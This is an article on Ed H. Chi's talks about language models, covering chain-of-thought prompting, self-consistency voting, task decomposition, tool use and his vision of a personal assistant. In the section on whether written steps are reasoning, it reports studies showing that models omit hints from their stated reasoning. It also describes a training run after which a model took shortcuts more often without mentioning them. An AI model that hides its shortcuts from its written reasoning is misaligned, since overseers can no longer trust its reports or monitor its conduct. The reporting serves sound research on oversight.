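# Ed H. Chi's talks and interviews on large language models and the future of AI

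## Who Ed Chi is and what record the talks have left

Ed H. Chi, who speaks in Taiwan under his Chinese name 紀懷新 (Chi Huai-hsin), is a computer scientist and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. He has worked on user interfaces since 1993, and his early research also covered information visualization, which turns data into pictures that people can explore. He later studied software that helps groups find and share information, then worked on the systems that choose videos and news for Google's users. In the 2020s he has worked mostly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini.

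Chi also speaks in public frequently, often in Taiwan. He explains how language models can reason through a problem, describes a personal assistant that would take over much of what search engines and recommender systems do now, and answers questions about where the technology falls short. The talks are of interest mainly because he helped build several of the systems he discusses. Most of the talks survive only as an abstract, a line in a programme or someone else's notes.

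### From social computing to chatbots

Chi earned three degrees at the University of Minnesota, including a doctorate, in six and a half years. His adviser was John Riedl. In *Blurring of the Boundary between Search and Recommendation*, Chi (2014) credited Riedl with leading the early work on collaborative filtering, which recommends things based on other people's choices. Chi later managed the Augmented Social Cognition Group at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which studied how social software helps groups to remember, think and reason. In the 2014 talk he described projects of this kind, including a search engine that drew on Delicious, a site where people saved and tagged web pages, and a system that compiled a personal newspaper from Twitter. He also tracked people's eye movements to learn how they take in social explanations for a search result or recommendation, such as that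 a friend liked it. He argued in the same talk that search and recommendation were merging, and that Apple's Siri and Google Now were already moving search towards the personal assistant.

A recommender system is software that chooses items, such as videos or news stories, for a particular person in a particular situation. Collaborative filtering does this by comparing people. If two people have liked many of the same films, the software offers each one the films that only the other has seen. Modern systems are more general. In a lecture at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU) in Taiwan, Chi started from three components: the user, the context and the item, according to 魏's *Speech by Dr. Ed. H. (VP of Research at Google DeepMind)*, an undated summary on the computer science department's website. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters,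 can take in all three and estimate, say, the probability that this user will watch this video at this hour and on this device. The system scores each candidate this way and shows the highest. Without information about the user, it can offer only what is popular at that time and place. With no information at all, Chi said, only mass marketing remains, which offers everybody the same thing.

Chi joined Google in 2013 and worked for years on systems like these, for YouTube, News, Ads and the Google Play store. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Chi, 2020), his invited talk at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, was still about recommendation with neural networks.

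A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually followed. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the penalty is about 0.1. If the probability is only 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Nothing in this procedure is specific to translation or programming, yet large models can do both. Chi admitted in *The LLM Revolution* (2023), credited to 紀 (his surname in Chinese), that many people in the field had not expected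 them to do so well.

Chi's move from recommending videos to modelling language was a fairly small one. In *Some Recent Advances in Google Brain*, he argued that sequential models matter for ranking and recommendation as well as for language. A person's viewing history is a sequence, so predicting the next video is much like predicting the next word. The same talk covered LaMDA, Google's early conversational language model. In the biography on his own website, Chi (2025) writes that he oversaw LaMDA's modelling and post-training (the training after the first, general stage), started the work on reasoning and co-invented chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These were group efforts, and Heng-Tze Cheng, a Google research director who has often appeared beside Chi in Taiwan, also led LaMDA.

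Chi then helped to launch Bard, Google's answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT, in 2023. (Google renamed it Gemini the next year.) At a press session in Taipei that year, he responded to the common impression that Google had been slow. According to *Google Bard 官方大解密* ("Google Bard officially decoded"), a report in Chinese on a Taiwanese technology site, he said that Google had been doing AI research since 2011 and that its researchers had written some of the field's foundational papers. He named *A Neural Conversational Model*, which led to LaMDA, and *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design that nearly all LLMs use. His answer is fair about research but doesn't explain why OpenAI was the first to release such a chatbot to the public. Google presented Bard as an experiment to find out how much people cared about translation, summaries or help with primary school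 mathematics.

More recently, Chi's team has demonstrated assistant agents called Astra, which take in sound and pictures as well as text. The programme for a Google forum in Taiwan in July 2024 still listed him as a Distinguished Scientist, but by September 2025 he was VP of Research. Lee (2026) also called him VP of Research in *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*, published in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES on 13 July 2026.

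By his own count, on his website, Chi has 39 patents, about 240 research articles and more than 1,000 product improvements at Google since 2013. He gave the number of improvements as more than 720 in the biography he used in 2023, and as more than 950 in the one for *The Future of Personalized Universal Assistant*, by Chi (2025), a lecture he gave that September. He does not define an improvement, which could be anything from a new ranking model to a small gain in an old one. In the lecture biography he also claims about $10.4 billion in annual revenue, which nobody outside Google can check; his website now gives the sum as "$xxB+". The Taipei press report repeats the figure of 720, but it very likely came from Chi or Google's press material, so it is not independent confirmation.

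### Primary school, middle school and cramming

At the Taipei session, Chi divided the development of a language model into pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting. Pre-training turns an untrained network into a predictor of text, and Chi said it takes the most money and resources. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, to produce the behaviour the developers want. Prompting is what a person gives the model when using it, such as an instruction, a question or a few solved examples.

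Chi gave an idea of how fine-tuning data is produced when a journalist asked him that day why Bard warned users that human reviewers might look at their conversations. He said the reviewers mainly checked the limits of the model's abilities, and that Google also filtered human ratings of Bard's answers and gave them to Bard to learn from.

He compared the process to schooling. Pre-training is primary school, where the model picks up basic language and knowledge, and fine-tuning is middle school. Prompting is last-minute cramming, or in the Chinese idiom 臨時抱佛腳, clasping the Buddha's feet once trouble has arrived. The reporter noted a laugh here.

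This comparison illustrates cost and order well. It also holds in a way that Chi may not have intended, because cramming does little for a pupil who never studied. Chi made a similar point about models in an August 2023 keynote at KDD, the Association for Computing Machinery's data mining conference. According to one audience member's published notes, *Reflections from KDD 2023* (2023), he said that better prompting helps advanced models more than simple ones, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning improves some small models.

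The comparison misleads most about prompting. Cramming changes what a pupil remembers, at least until the exam is over, but a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When the conversation ends, the model retains none of it, though other software may store the text and supply it again later. A prompt is more like a sheet of notes that the pupil may take into the exam. The comparison also badly undersells prompting by making it sound like a poor substitute for learning. Chain-of-thought, Chi's best-known research, began as a way of writing prompts.

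Chi's comparison to school years is also a little inaccurate. Schools teach easy things first, whereas pre-training mixes nursery rhymes with quantum mechanics, and most of a 2023 model's knowledge, at every level of difficulty, came from pre-training. Fine-tuning mainly shaped how the model used that knowledge, which is more like job training than middle school. Since then, developers have put far more effort into the later training that teaches models to solve problems, so Chi's comparison fits better now than when he made it.

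The school years also don't work as a measure of Bard's ability, because a human pupil who can do hard problems can nearly always do easy ones. Bard could write code and answer questions well beyond middle school, but Google could not promise that it would avoid elementary mistakes, so Chi would not yet call it a very accomplished student.

### The surviving record

Chi reuses his talks, so the abstract for one often describes another. After KDD he was due to give *The LLM Revolution* again on 17 August 2023, at a one-day camp that Google and National Taiwan University held in Taipei. The programme is *AI 創新研究營* (2023), by 臺大AI中心, the university's AI centre. The talk was also on the schedule of the Taiwan AI Academy's conference on 15 September. In July 2024 a version with a new subtitle was the first main lecture at the Tainan session of a larger forum and the second in Taipei. *Google AI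 Academic Forum 2024* (2024), by 臺大AI中心, includes both programmes and the notices announcing that the sessions would move online as a typhoon approached.

The newer talk is about the assistant. Taiwan AI Academy (2025) lists it as a keynote on 10 September 2025, the day before Chi's lecture at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, also lists it. *Personalization in the Era of Super(?)-intelligence* (Caverlee, 2026), the published record of another keynote at WSDM, gives the conference's location as Boise, Idaho, and its dates as 22 to 26 February 2026.

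| Date | Venue | Title or subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2014 | RecSys workshop, Foster City | Blurring of the Boundary between Search and Recommendation | Abstract by Chi |
| 2020 | ICML workshop | Beyond Being Accurate | Programme entry for Chi |
| Undated | Academia Sinica, Taipei | Some Recent Advances in Google Brain | Abstract by Chi |
| August 2023 | KDD, Long Beach | The LLM Revolution: Implications from Chatbots and Tool-use to Reasoning | Video; notes in *Reflections from KDD 2023* |
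| 17 August 2023 | AI camp, National Taiwan University | Same talk | Programme from 臺大AI中心 |
| 15 September 2023 | Taiwan AI Academy conference | Same talk | Abstract by 紀 |
| 2023, day unknown | Google press session, Taipei | Bard | Press report, *Google Bard 官方大解密* |
| 24 and 26 July 2024 | Google AI Academic Forum, online | The LLM Revolution: History, Development, and Implications | Programme from 臺大AI中心 |
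| Undated | NYCU | The Future of Discovery Assistance | Summary by 魏 |
| 10 September 2025 | Taiwan AI Academy conference | The Future of Personalized Universal Assistant | Programme from Taiwan AI Academy |
| 11 September 2025 | Academia Sinica, Taipei | Same talk | Abstract by Chi |
| February 2026 | WSDM, Boise | Same talk | Keynote listing from WSDM |
| July 2026 | Press remarks | From fast to slow thinking in AI | Press report by Lee |

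Two of the undated entries can be roughly dated. The NYCU lecture probably took place after July 2024, because its summary gives Chi's title as vice president and that month's forum programme does not. The Google Brain talk must be older than most of the list, since Google merged Brain into DeepMind in April 2023. The press session took place while Chi was visiting Taiwan for academic exchanges, so it could date from either his August or his September 2023 trip.

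The KDD keynote is the best documented of the talks because there is a video of it, which is the primary source for what Chi said there. A machine-made summary of the video is useful for finding where a subject comes up, but such summaries can omit qualifications or merge separate remarks, so it is not evidence of Chi's wording.

Notes by audience members have similar faults. *Reflections from KDD 2023*, written by someone who was presenting research at the same conference, treats "instruction tuning" and "prompt engineering" as the same thing. Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning that changes the model's parameters, while prompt engineering is the wording of prompts and leaves them unchanged. Chi may have spoken loosely, but he specializes in this subject, so a mistake in the notes seems more likely to me.

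According to the same notes, Chi remarked that people could not fly a hundred years ago and now complain when a flight is half an hour late. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, so either Chi or the note-taker rounded the figure, and only the video can show which.

Chi wrote his abstracts himself, but he wrote them before the events, so they are better evidence of what he planned to talk about than of what he said. The abstract may still be the best record of his lecture of 11 September 2025, because Academia Sinica's list of lectures includes a video of Min-Hsiu Hsieh's October talk but none of Chi's. Programmes are weaker evidence than abstracts, since they establish only a title, a date and an intention to appear.

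The two local reports, from NYCU and from the press session, are the only sources here for some of Chi's more quotable remarks, and both need careful reading. 魏 mixes summary and opinion without marking which is which. For example, the prediction that recommendation with language models will end up "much superior" is not in quotation marks in the report and could be 魏's or Chi's. The Taipei report separates the two better, putting the reporter's own asides in brackets, but it sometimes credits Google or "the team" with a statement that Chi may have made. It is also in Chinese, so any English wording of what Chi said there, including the school comparison, is a translation of a journalist's paraphrase.

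## How Chi explains reasoning in language models

Chi gave his fullest account of reasoning in the KDD keynote of August 2023. ChatTube's *Exploring the Revolution of Language Models*, a time-stamped, software-generated summary of the video, preserves the order of the argument. Chi began with personal computers, the internet, speech recognition and machine translation. He said that by 2016 neural networks could describe a photograph in free text and beat people at recognizing objects, yet daily life had hardly changed. He expected language models to change it, because a single model could now do tasks that had each needed a separate network. He then explained how people build and prompt these models, how outside sources help the models avoid errors and, from about the 52nd minute, how they can reason. Hobmann (2023), in *Expanding Our Reach*, also recalled a timeline of technology followed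 by ways to improve LLMs.

Chi's account of reasoning simplifies the history. In it, scale produced abilities that surprised the field, and good prompts then drew out the ability to work through a problem in stages. Lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI, 2023) list scale, instruction tuning, training on human preferences, prompting, retrieval and tool use as separate causes of the jump in ability between 2021 and 2023.

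Chi covered four techniques in the part on reasoning:

- Chain-of-thought prompting puts solved examples in the prompt, with their working, so that the model writes out working of its own.
- Self-consistency runs the model several times on one question and takes the most common answer.
- Task decomposition splits a problem into smaller questions and answers them in order, each with the help of earlier answers.
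- Instruction fine-tuning trains the model further on many instructions paired with good responses.

Of these techniques, only instruction fine-tuning is a form of training. Chi does not always distinguish between the others. In his abstract for the September 2023 version of the talk, he credited "Chain-of-Thought approaches" with breaking a problem down, solving the smaller problems and combining the solutions, which is closer to task decomposition. A chain of thought may split a problem up, but it doesn't have to list the parts first, and the two methods scored very differently in tests.

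### Chi's share in the research

Chi co-authored the main papers on all these techniques but is not the first author of any of them. He is seventh of nine authors on the chain-of-thought paper, which Jason Wei led, and fifth of eight on the self-consistency paper, which Xuezhi Wang led. He is last of eleven on the decomposition paper, where Denny Zhou is first. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) also lists him as one of more than thirty authors on *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022).

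Zhou has at least as good a claim as Chi to credit for the research programme. His speaker biography at Yale FDS says he founded and led Google Brain's reasoning group, and the host who introduced him at his Stanford lecture, *Large Language Model Reasoning*, called that group the pioneer of chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency. Chi's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a senior lead in Google Brain from April 2021, heading about 120 people. So when Chi writes that he "initiated and oversaw" the work on reasoning, he is probably describing a senior manager's role. "Co-inventing" is a fair description for one of nine authors, although an author list can't show who had the idea.

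### Examples with the working shown

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added working to the example answers in a prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while theirs also explains that two cans of three make six, and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts then ask about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys six more. The model answered 27 after the standard prompt. After the prompt with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

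A plausible reason for the difference is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little before giving an immediate answer. If the model first writes a chain of steps z for the question x, it then predicts the answer y from p(y | x, z), with every intermediate result available as text.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model that checked solutions. GPT-3 itself rose from 15.6% to 46.9% with the new prompt. The prompt made no difference on single-step problems, where PaLM already scored 94.1%.

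Chi said at KDD that chain-of-thought prompting does nothing for some small models. If anything, this understates the problem, because small models often got worse. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6% because it wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues say the benefit begins at around 100 billion parameters, but that seems too high even on their own results, since a 62-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 9.6% to 29.9%.

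Wei and colleagues also tested why chains of thought helped. The largest LaMDA scored 6.5% with a standard prompt and 14.3% with chains of thought. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before the answer, which allows extra computation but no words, and 6.1% when it wrote the explanation after the answer. The gain in that model therefore depended on writing the steps in words before the answer, and neither longer output nor a reminder of relevant knowledge could explain it.

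### Voting, and splitting the problem

A single chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) therefore sampled 40 chains for each question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counted how often each final answer appeared. One question was how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bicycle trip, if the first comes after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The model's most likely chain gave 40 miles, but two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations.

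The arithmetic of voting is easy to do by hand. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of five chains is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The vote is right if at least three chains are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The 10 in the sum is the number of ways to choose which three of the five chains are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. Voting raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. It makes a weak model worse, though, because if each chain has a 40% chance of being right, the same sum gives about 32%.

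When many answers are possible, the vote can succeed even if most chains fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. Of 40 chains, about 12 will agree on the right answer, and that answer wins as long as no wrong answer gets as many votes. The method therefore depends on an assumption that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states explicitly, that incorrect paths are likely to be diverse and their errors random.

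The assumption fails when the chains share an error. The chains are sampled randomly, but they all come from one network, so if that network tends to misread a certain phrase, most of the chains will misread it. For example, again with two possible answers, a model might be right with probability 0.9 on half of a test's questions and 0.3 on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote over five chains raises accuracy to 99% on the easy half but lowers it to 16% on the hard half, so the overall score drops to about 58%.

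PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, so its wrong answers evidently varied enough for voting to help. Wang and colleagues found that sampling five or ten chains of reasoning usually gave most of the improvement.

| Model | Standard prompt (Wei and colleagues) | Chain of thought (Wei and colleagues) | Vote of 40 chains (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 8 billion parameters | 3.2% | 1.6% | – |
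| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | – |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 19.7% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 74.4% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the two teams' scores for a single chain differ by up to three points. The results are also dated, since GSM8K is now far too easy to separate the leading models.

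According to *Reflections from KDD 2023*, Chi suggested using the vote for critical tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of chains that agreed was a good guide to whether the answer was correct. But chains can also agree because they share a misconception, and mistaking that agreement for evidence of a correct answer is risky in a critical task. The vote also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it can't find a majority among essays.

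Task decomposition deals with problems harder than the examples in the prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model list easier subproblems, then solve them one at a time, with each answer added to the next prompt. In one test, the model joined the last letter of each word in a list, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". It first solved "think, machine" to get "ke", then added "g". For lists of 12 words, accuracy was 74.0%, against 31.8% with an ordinary chain of thought. On SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 99.7% on commands longer than the examples.

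On school mathematics the advantage nearly disappeared, with the GSM8K score rising only from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems of five or more steps but fell slightly on two-step problems. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the problems it had failed once a person had split them up correctly. At KDD Chi suggested either asking the model to break the task down or doing it yourself. On this evidence doing it yourself works better, but it leaves the user to find the right split, which is trivial for a list of words but the hardest part of a mathematics problem.

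### Search engines and calculators

Chi's other way to improve a model's answers is to give it outside help. In the keynote he distinguished parametric knowledge, stored in a model's parameters, from non-parametric knowledge, stored in documents and databases. Retrieval augmentation combines the two. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Developers can update the documents without retraining the model.

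Tool use is more general. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a sum, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there. Chi wrote that models able to call search and recommendation engines could become assistants that summarize the results. A chatbot would then be using the systems he had spent years building. In the same paragraph of the abstract, he also counts writing emails and presentations as tool use, though in those cases a person is using the model as a tool.

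Wei and colleagues had already measured a simple case by passing the equations in each chain to a Python program, which raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K only from 56.9% to 58.6%. The largest LaMDA model, which was worse at arithmetic, gained more on an easier set of problems, from 57.9% to 69.3%. A calculator can correct arithmetic but not a bad plan, and when Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's failed chains, they judged that 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. Similarly, retrieval can supply a missing fact and so make hallucination, a fluent but false statement, less likely, but the model still has to use the retrieved passage properly.

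Tool use has held up best of the ideas in this part of the keynote, because agents that search, run code and act through other programs are now ordinary products.

### Whether the written steps are reasoning

Wei and colleagues explicitly left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". In his abstract, Chi is less cautious and describes models as using "logical reasoning" on each smaller problem.

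Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objects to that kind of language. In the announcement for a talk, ThinkND's *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, he urged people not to ascribe reasoning to "approximate retrieval", by which he meant producing text that resembles what the model has seen. By March 2025 he was lecturing on models trained specifically to reason. Translational AI Center's *From LLMs To LRMs* (2025) lists his subjects, including whether the tokens these models generate "represent true reasoning". The two objections are separate, because a model might solve new problems and still give a false account of how it did so.

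One result in the self-consistency paper gives the sceptics some support. Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the worked examples with random ones, leaving only the final answers correct, so the working made no sense. LaMDA's score fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%. The model can hardly have been learning arithmetic from the examples, which mostly supplied a format. This is compatible with Chi's view that prompts draw out an ability the model already has, but it also shows that it mattered little whether the examples made sense.

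The evidence on false accounts is stronger. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

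Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan nevertheless argue, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that chains of thought give people a view of a model's reasoning that they can use to watch for deception, and that developers must strive to preserve that view. Their position fits the evidence quite well. The test with explanations placed after the answer suggests that written steps can help a model reach its answer, while the hint experiments show that the steps can leave out something that decided it. The steps are therefore useful but incomplete evidence of what a model is doing.

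Results are a better reply to the charge that language models only retrieve what they were trained on. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that many researchers had expected it to be 2. No model could have retrieved that result, because nobody had found it before. The proof may well recombine known techniques, as most proofs by people do.

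ARC-AGI-3 instead places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup. If reasoning means reaching correct conclusions on new problems through intermediate steps, these systems reason, and Chi was right to use the word. It is still an open problem whether the steps they report are the ones they used.

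### From prompts to training

The researchers who developed these prompting methods did not see them as final. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2022 that prompting "might not be the optimal method for teaching reasoning skills". Wang and colleagues suggested using the answers that won the vote as training data, so that a model could later answer correctly in one attempt. In the instruction fine-tuning paper that Chi co-wrote the same year, the training examples already included chains of thought.

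Developers have since gone much further with reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of this training, the model writes many chains of reasoning for a problem with a checkable answer. A program rewards the chains that end correctly, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make such chains more likely. Nobody has to write the steps, and the model can find methods that were not in any example. AI Engineer's *Thinking Deeper in Gemini* (2025), the record of a talk by Google DeepMind's Jack Rae, describes the result as an adjustable loop of computation before the final answer. A developer can allow more computation for a hard question and less for an easy one.

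By September 2025 Chi was describing "a single multimodal large model with reasoning abilities", which makes reasoning a property of the model that no longer depends on a clever prompt. Models still do better on hard problems when they work in steps, try more than once and use outside tools, which was the central idea of the 2023 keynote. But training has largely replaced the craft of writing the worked examples, which was always unreliable. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, where the model had to track whether a coin was heads up, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on which of three authors had written the examples.

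The instructions and software around a model still matter. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

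## The universal personal assistant

Chi expected language models that can call search and recommendation engines to become assistants. His fullest version of that idea is the universal personal assistant, a single AI system that sees, hears, remembers and reasons, and helps one person with all kinds of tasks.

When someone learning the guitar types the name of a chord, a search engine returns pages about it. A recommender puts a guitar lesson in the player's feed without a request, but it can't ask what the player finds hard. A chatbot explains the chord and writes a practice plan, then does nothing until the next question. An assistant of the kind Chi describes could watch the player's fingers through a camera, remember that the same chord change went wrong last week, find a lesson on it and suggest a time to practise.

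Chi describes a narrower assistant than his employer, Google, does. In the abstract for his September 2025 lecture, he wrote of assistance "for discovery and learning" that would succeed older tools for recommendation and decision support. Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* adds everyday chores and "mundane admin". It describes Project Mariner, a research prototype whose agents can work on up to ten tasks at once, including bookings and purchases. Google also plans to make its Gemini model a "world model" that can plan by simulating parts of the world. Chi may well agree with all of this, but Google's page is not evidence that he does.

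### From search to companion

The idea goes back to Chi's 2014 argument that search and recommendation were merging. He wrote that search engines had become more social and personal, while recommenders increasingly let people tune and direct the results, as they would in a search. He was right about the direction but early. Jannach and Chen (2022) complained in *Conversational Recommendation* that assistants such as Siri still didn't hold a conversation to find out what sort of restaurant a person might like.

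That same year Chi co-wrote *Towards Companion Recommendation Systems* (Christakopoulou, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a position paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The paper treats recommendation as a collaboration in which the system offers something and the person shows whether it was worth having. It argues that a true companion should help people become more knowledgeable, healthy and happy, so developers would have to build users' values into its design, evaluation, training objectives and style of interaction. The training objective is probably the hardest of these to change. If developers reward a system for clicks, it will learn to get clicks, even if they call it a companion.

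The paper's first author, Konstantina Christakopoulou of Google DeepMind, later showed how part of this could work. In the talk *ALLY*, Christakopoulou (2023) said that people want more control over recommendations and describe their long-term interests in much finer detail than recommenders do. According to the slides, 51% of interests lasted at least a year and only 9% lasted less than a week. An ordinary feed mixes long-lived and short-lived interests together.

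Her system sorted each person's viewing history into "journeys", such as learning the ukulele as a beginner. It represented each video as a list of numbers and compared that list with the person's existing journeys. It added the video to a journey if the two were similar enough, and otherwise started a new one. A language model then named each journey based on the titles of its videos. The sorting has to be personal because a video about growing basil might belong to one viewer's gardening journey and another's pizza-making journey.

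At KDD in August 2023, Chi shifted his focus from the companion to the assistant. According to ChatTube's summary of the video, the goal was a more natural and proactive personal assistant that could help with planning and make suggestions unprompted. Chi seems to have linked this to Google's mission to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful, since the summary describes the benefits in nearly the same words.

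### User, context and item

Chi's lecture at NYCU shows how much of the assistant comes from recommender research. Of the cases in his scheme of user, context and item, 魏, in *The Future of Discovery Assistance*, describes only mass marketing, where all three are missing. A small invented example shows the others. Suppose that a service has two users, Mei and Jun, and two videos, and that these are the probabilities that each person will watch what the service offers:

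| Situation and video | Mei | Jun |
|---|---|---|
| Morning train, news bulletin | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Morning train, film | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Evening at home, news bulletin | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Evening at home, film | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With full information, the service picks the better video for each person in each situation, and they watch it 52.5% of the time on average. Removing a component means averaging over it. Without the user, the service offers both people the bulletin in the morning and the film in the evening, and the rate falls to 50%. Without the context, it always offers Mei the bulletin and Jun the film, and the rate is 45%. Without either, it offers both people the film at all hours, and the rate is 40%. If the service also can't distinguish the videos, it can only send everybody the same thing.

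Context mattered more than the user in these made-up numbers, and it can also matter a lot in practice. PhoneArena's *Google AI improves app recommendations and downloads* reports an example that Chi gave in Taiwan from his work on Google's app store. Tablet users lean towards video and entertainment apps, while phone users often look for apps that organize their day.

An assistant that sees and remembers can draw on far more context, including whatever is in front of the camera, and the item it recommends can be an answer, a warning or a restaurant booking as well as an entry in a catalogue. In an example Chi gave at NYCU, the assistant would recognize the closest restaurant, look up its opening hours and infer from recent searches whether the person was in the mood for its food. Any map application can already do the first two. The third is new and harder than it sounds, because someone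 who recently searched for ramen may have already eaten it and no longer want it.

Chi's idea was for YouTube to treat each choice as a reflection of the person's current state and adjust in real time, instead of simply serving the video they are most likely to watch. 魏 adds that Google will need many tweaks to get this right.

Chi also played demonstration videos of Project Astra, Google DeepMind's prototype assistant. In them, Astra recognized places and sketches, and it remembered where it had seen objects earlier. This goes well beyond a recommender's memory, which records what people chose, because Astra could also recall things that had only been in view. The videos show that Astra could do this at least once, but they are poor evidence of how often it succeeded, because a company picks its own demonstrations.

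### One model, fitted to one person

The first of the three trends in Chi's 2025 abstract is the move to a single multimodal model that can reason, with images, video and sound as inputs as well as text. Older voice assistants turned speech into text and passed only the text to another program, which lost everything in the voice except the words. A groaned "Great, another meeting" could then be read as enthusiasm. A single model can process the words, the tone and the calendar on the screen together.

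The assistant still can't take in all of a person's data at once. Gemini 3 accepts a million tokens, but Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's answer is "context packing", which finds the relevant pieces and condenses them into the model's working memory. Choosing a few emails out of 50,000 for the model to use is a recommendation problem, so Chi's old field remains part of the new assistant. Recommendation mistakes also carry over. If the selection misses the email that cancelled a trip, the model may still plan the trip.

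The second trend is research on personalization and user alignment, which Chi names separately. Personalization fits an assistant to a person's facts and tastes, such as a vegetarian diet or a liking for short answers. User alignment fits its behaviour to the person's goals and values. A system could personalize well but align poorly, for example by learning which videos will keep a tired person awake. Chi called this "fundamental research", which suggests he did not consider the problem solved.

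### Fast conversation and slow planning

For the third trend, Chi borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularized the names System 1 for fast, automatic thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate thinking. Chi wants one assistant to do both, because people in conversation expect an answer within a second or so, while a good plan may take minutes of searching and checking.

Chi's abstract leaves open how to combine them, but other researchers at Google DeepMind have published a design. Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić (2024), in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow*, split an assistant into a Talker, which converses, and a Reasoner, which plans, calls tools and keeps a structured record of what it has inferred about the user. The two communicate through a shared memory. The Talker writes each reply from the user's latest message, the conversation so far and the newest record in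 memory, b_mem. It normally doesn't wait for the Reasoner to finish the next record, b_(t+1), so it answers quickly but can rely on slightly old information.

Christakopoulou and colleagues tried the design on a sleep coach. The Talker and the Reasoner both used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with different instructions, and the record had fields for the user's sleep problem, goals, habits and obstacles. In the sample conversation, the user mentions noise and light and asks for a plan. The record still placed the conversation in an early phase, in which the coach is only getting to know the user, so the Talker immediately produced a generic plan. They call this a "snap judgement". To prevent it, they instruct the Talker to wait for the Reasoner whenever the record shows that the user is in the planning phase.

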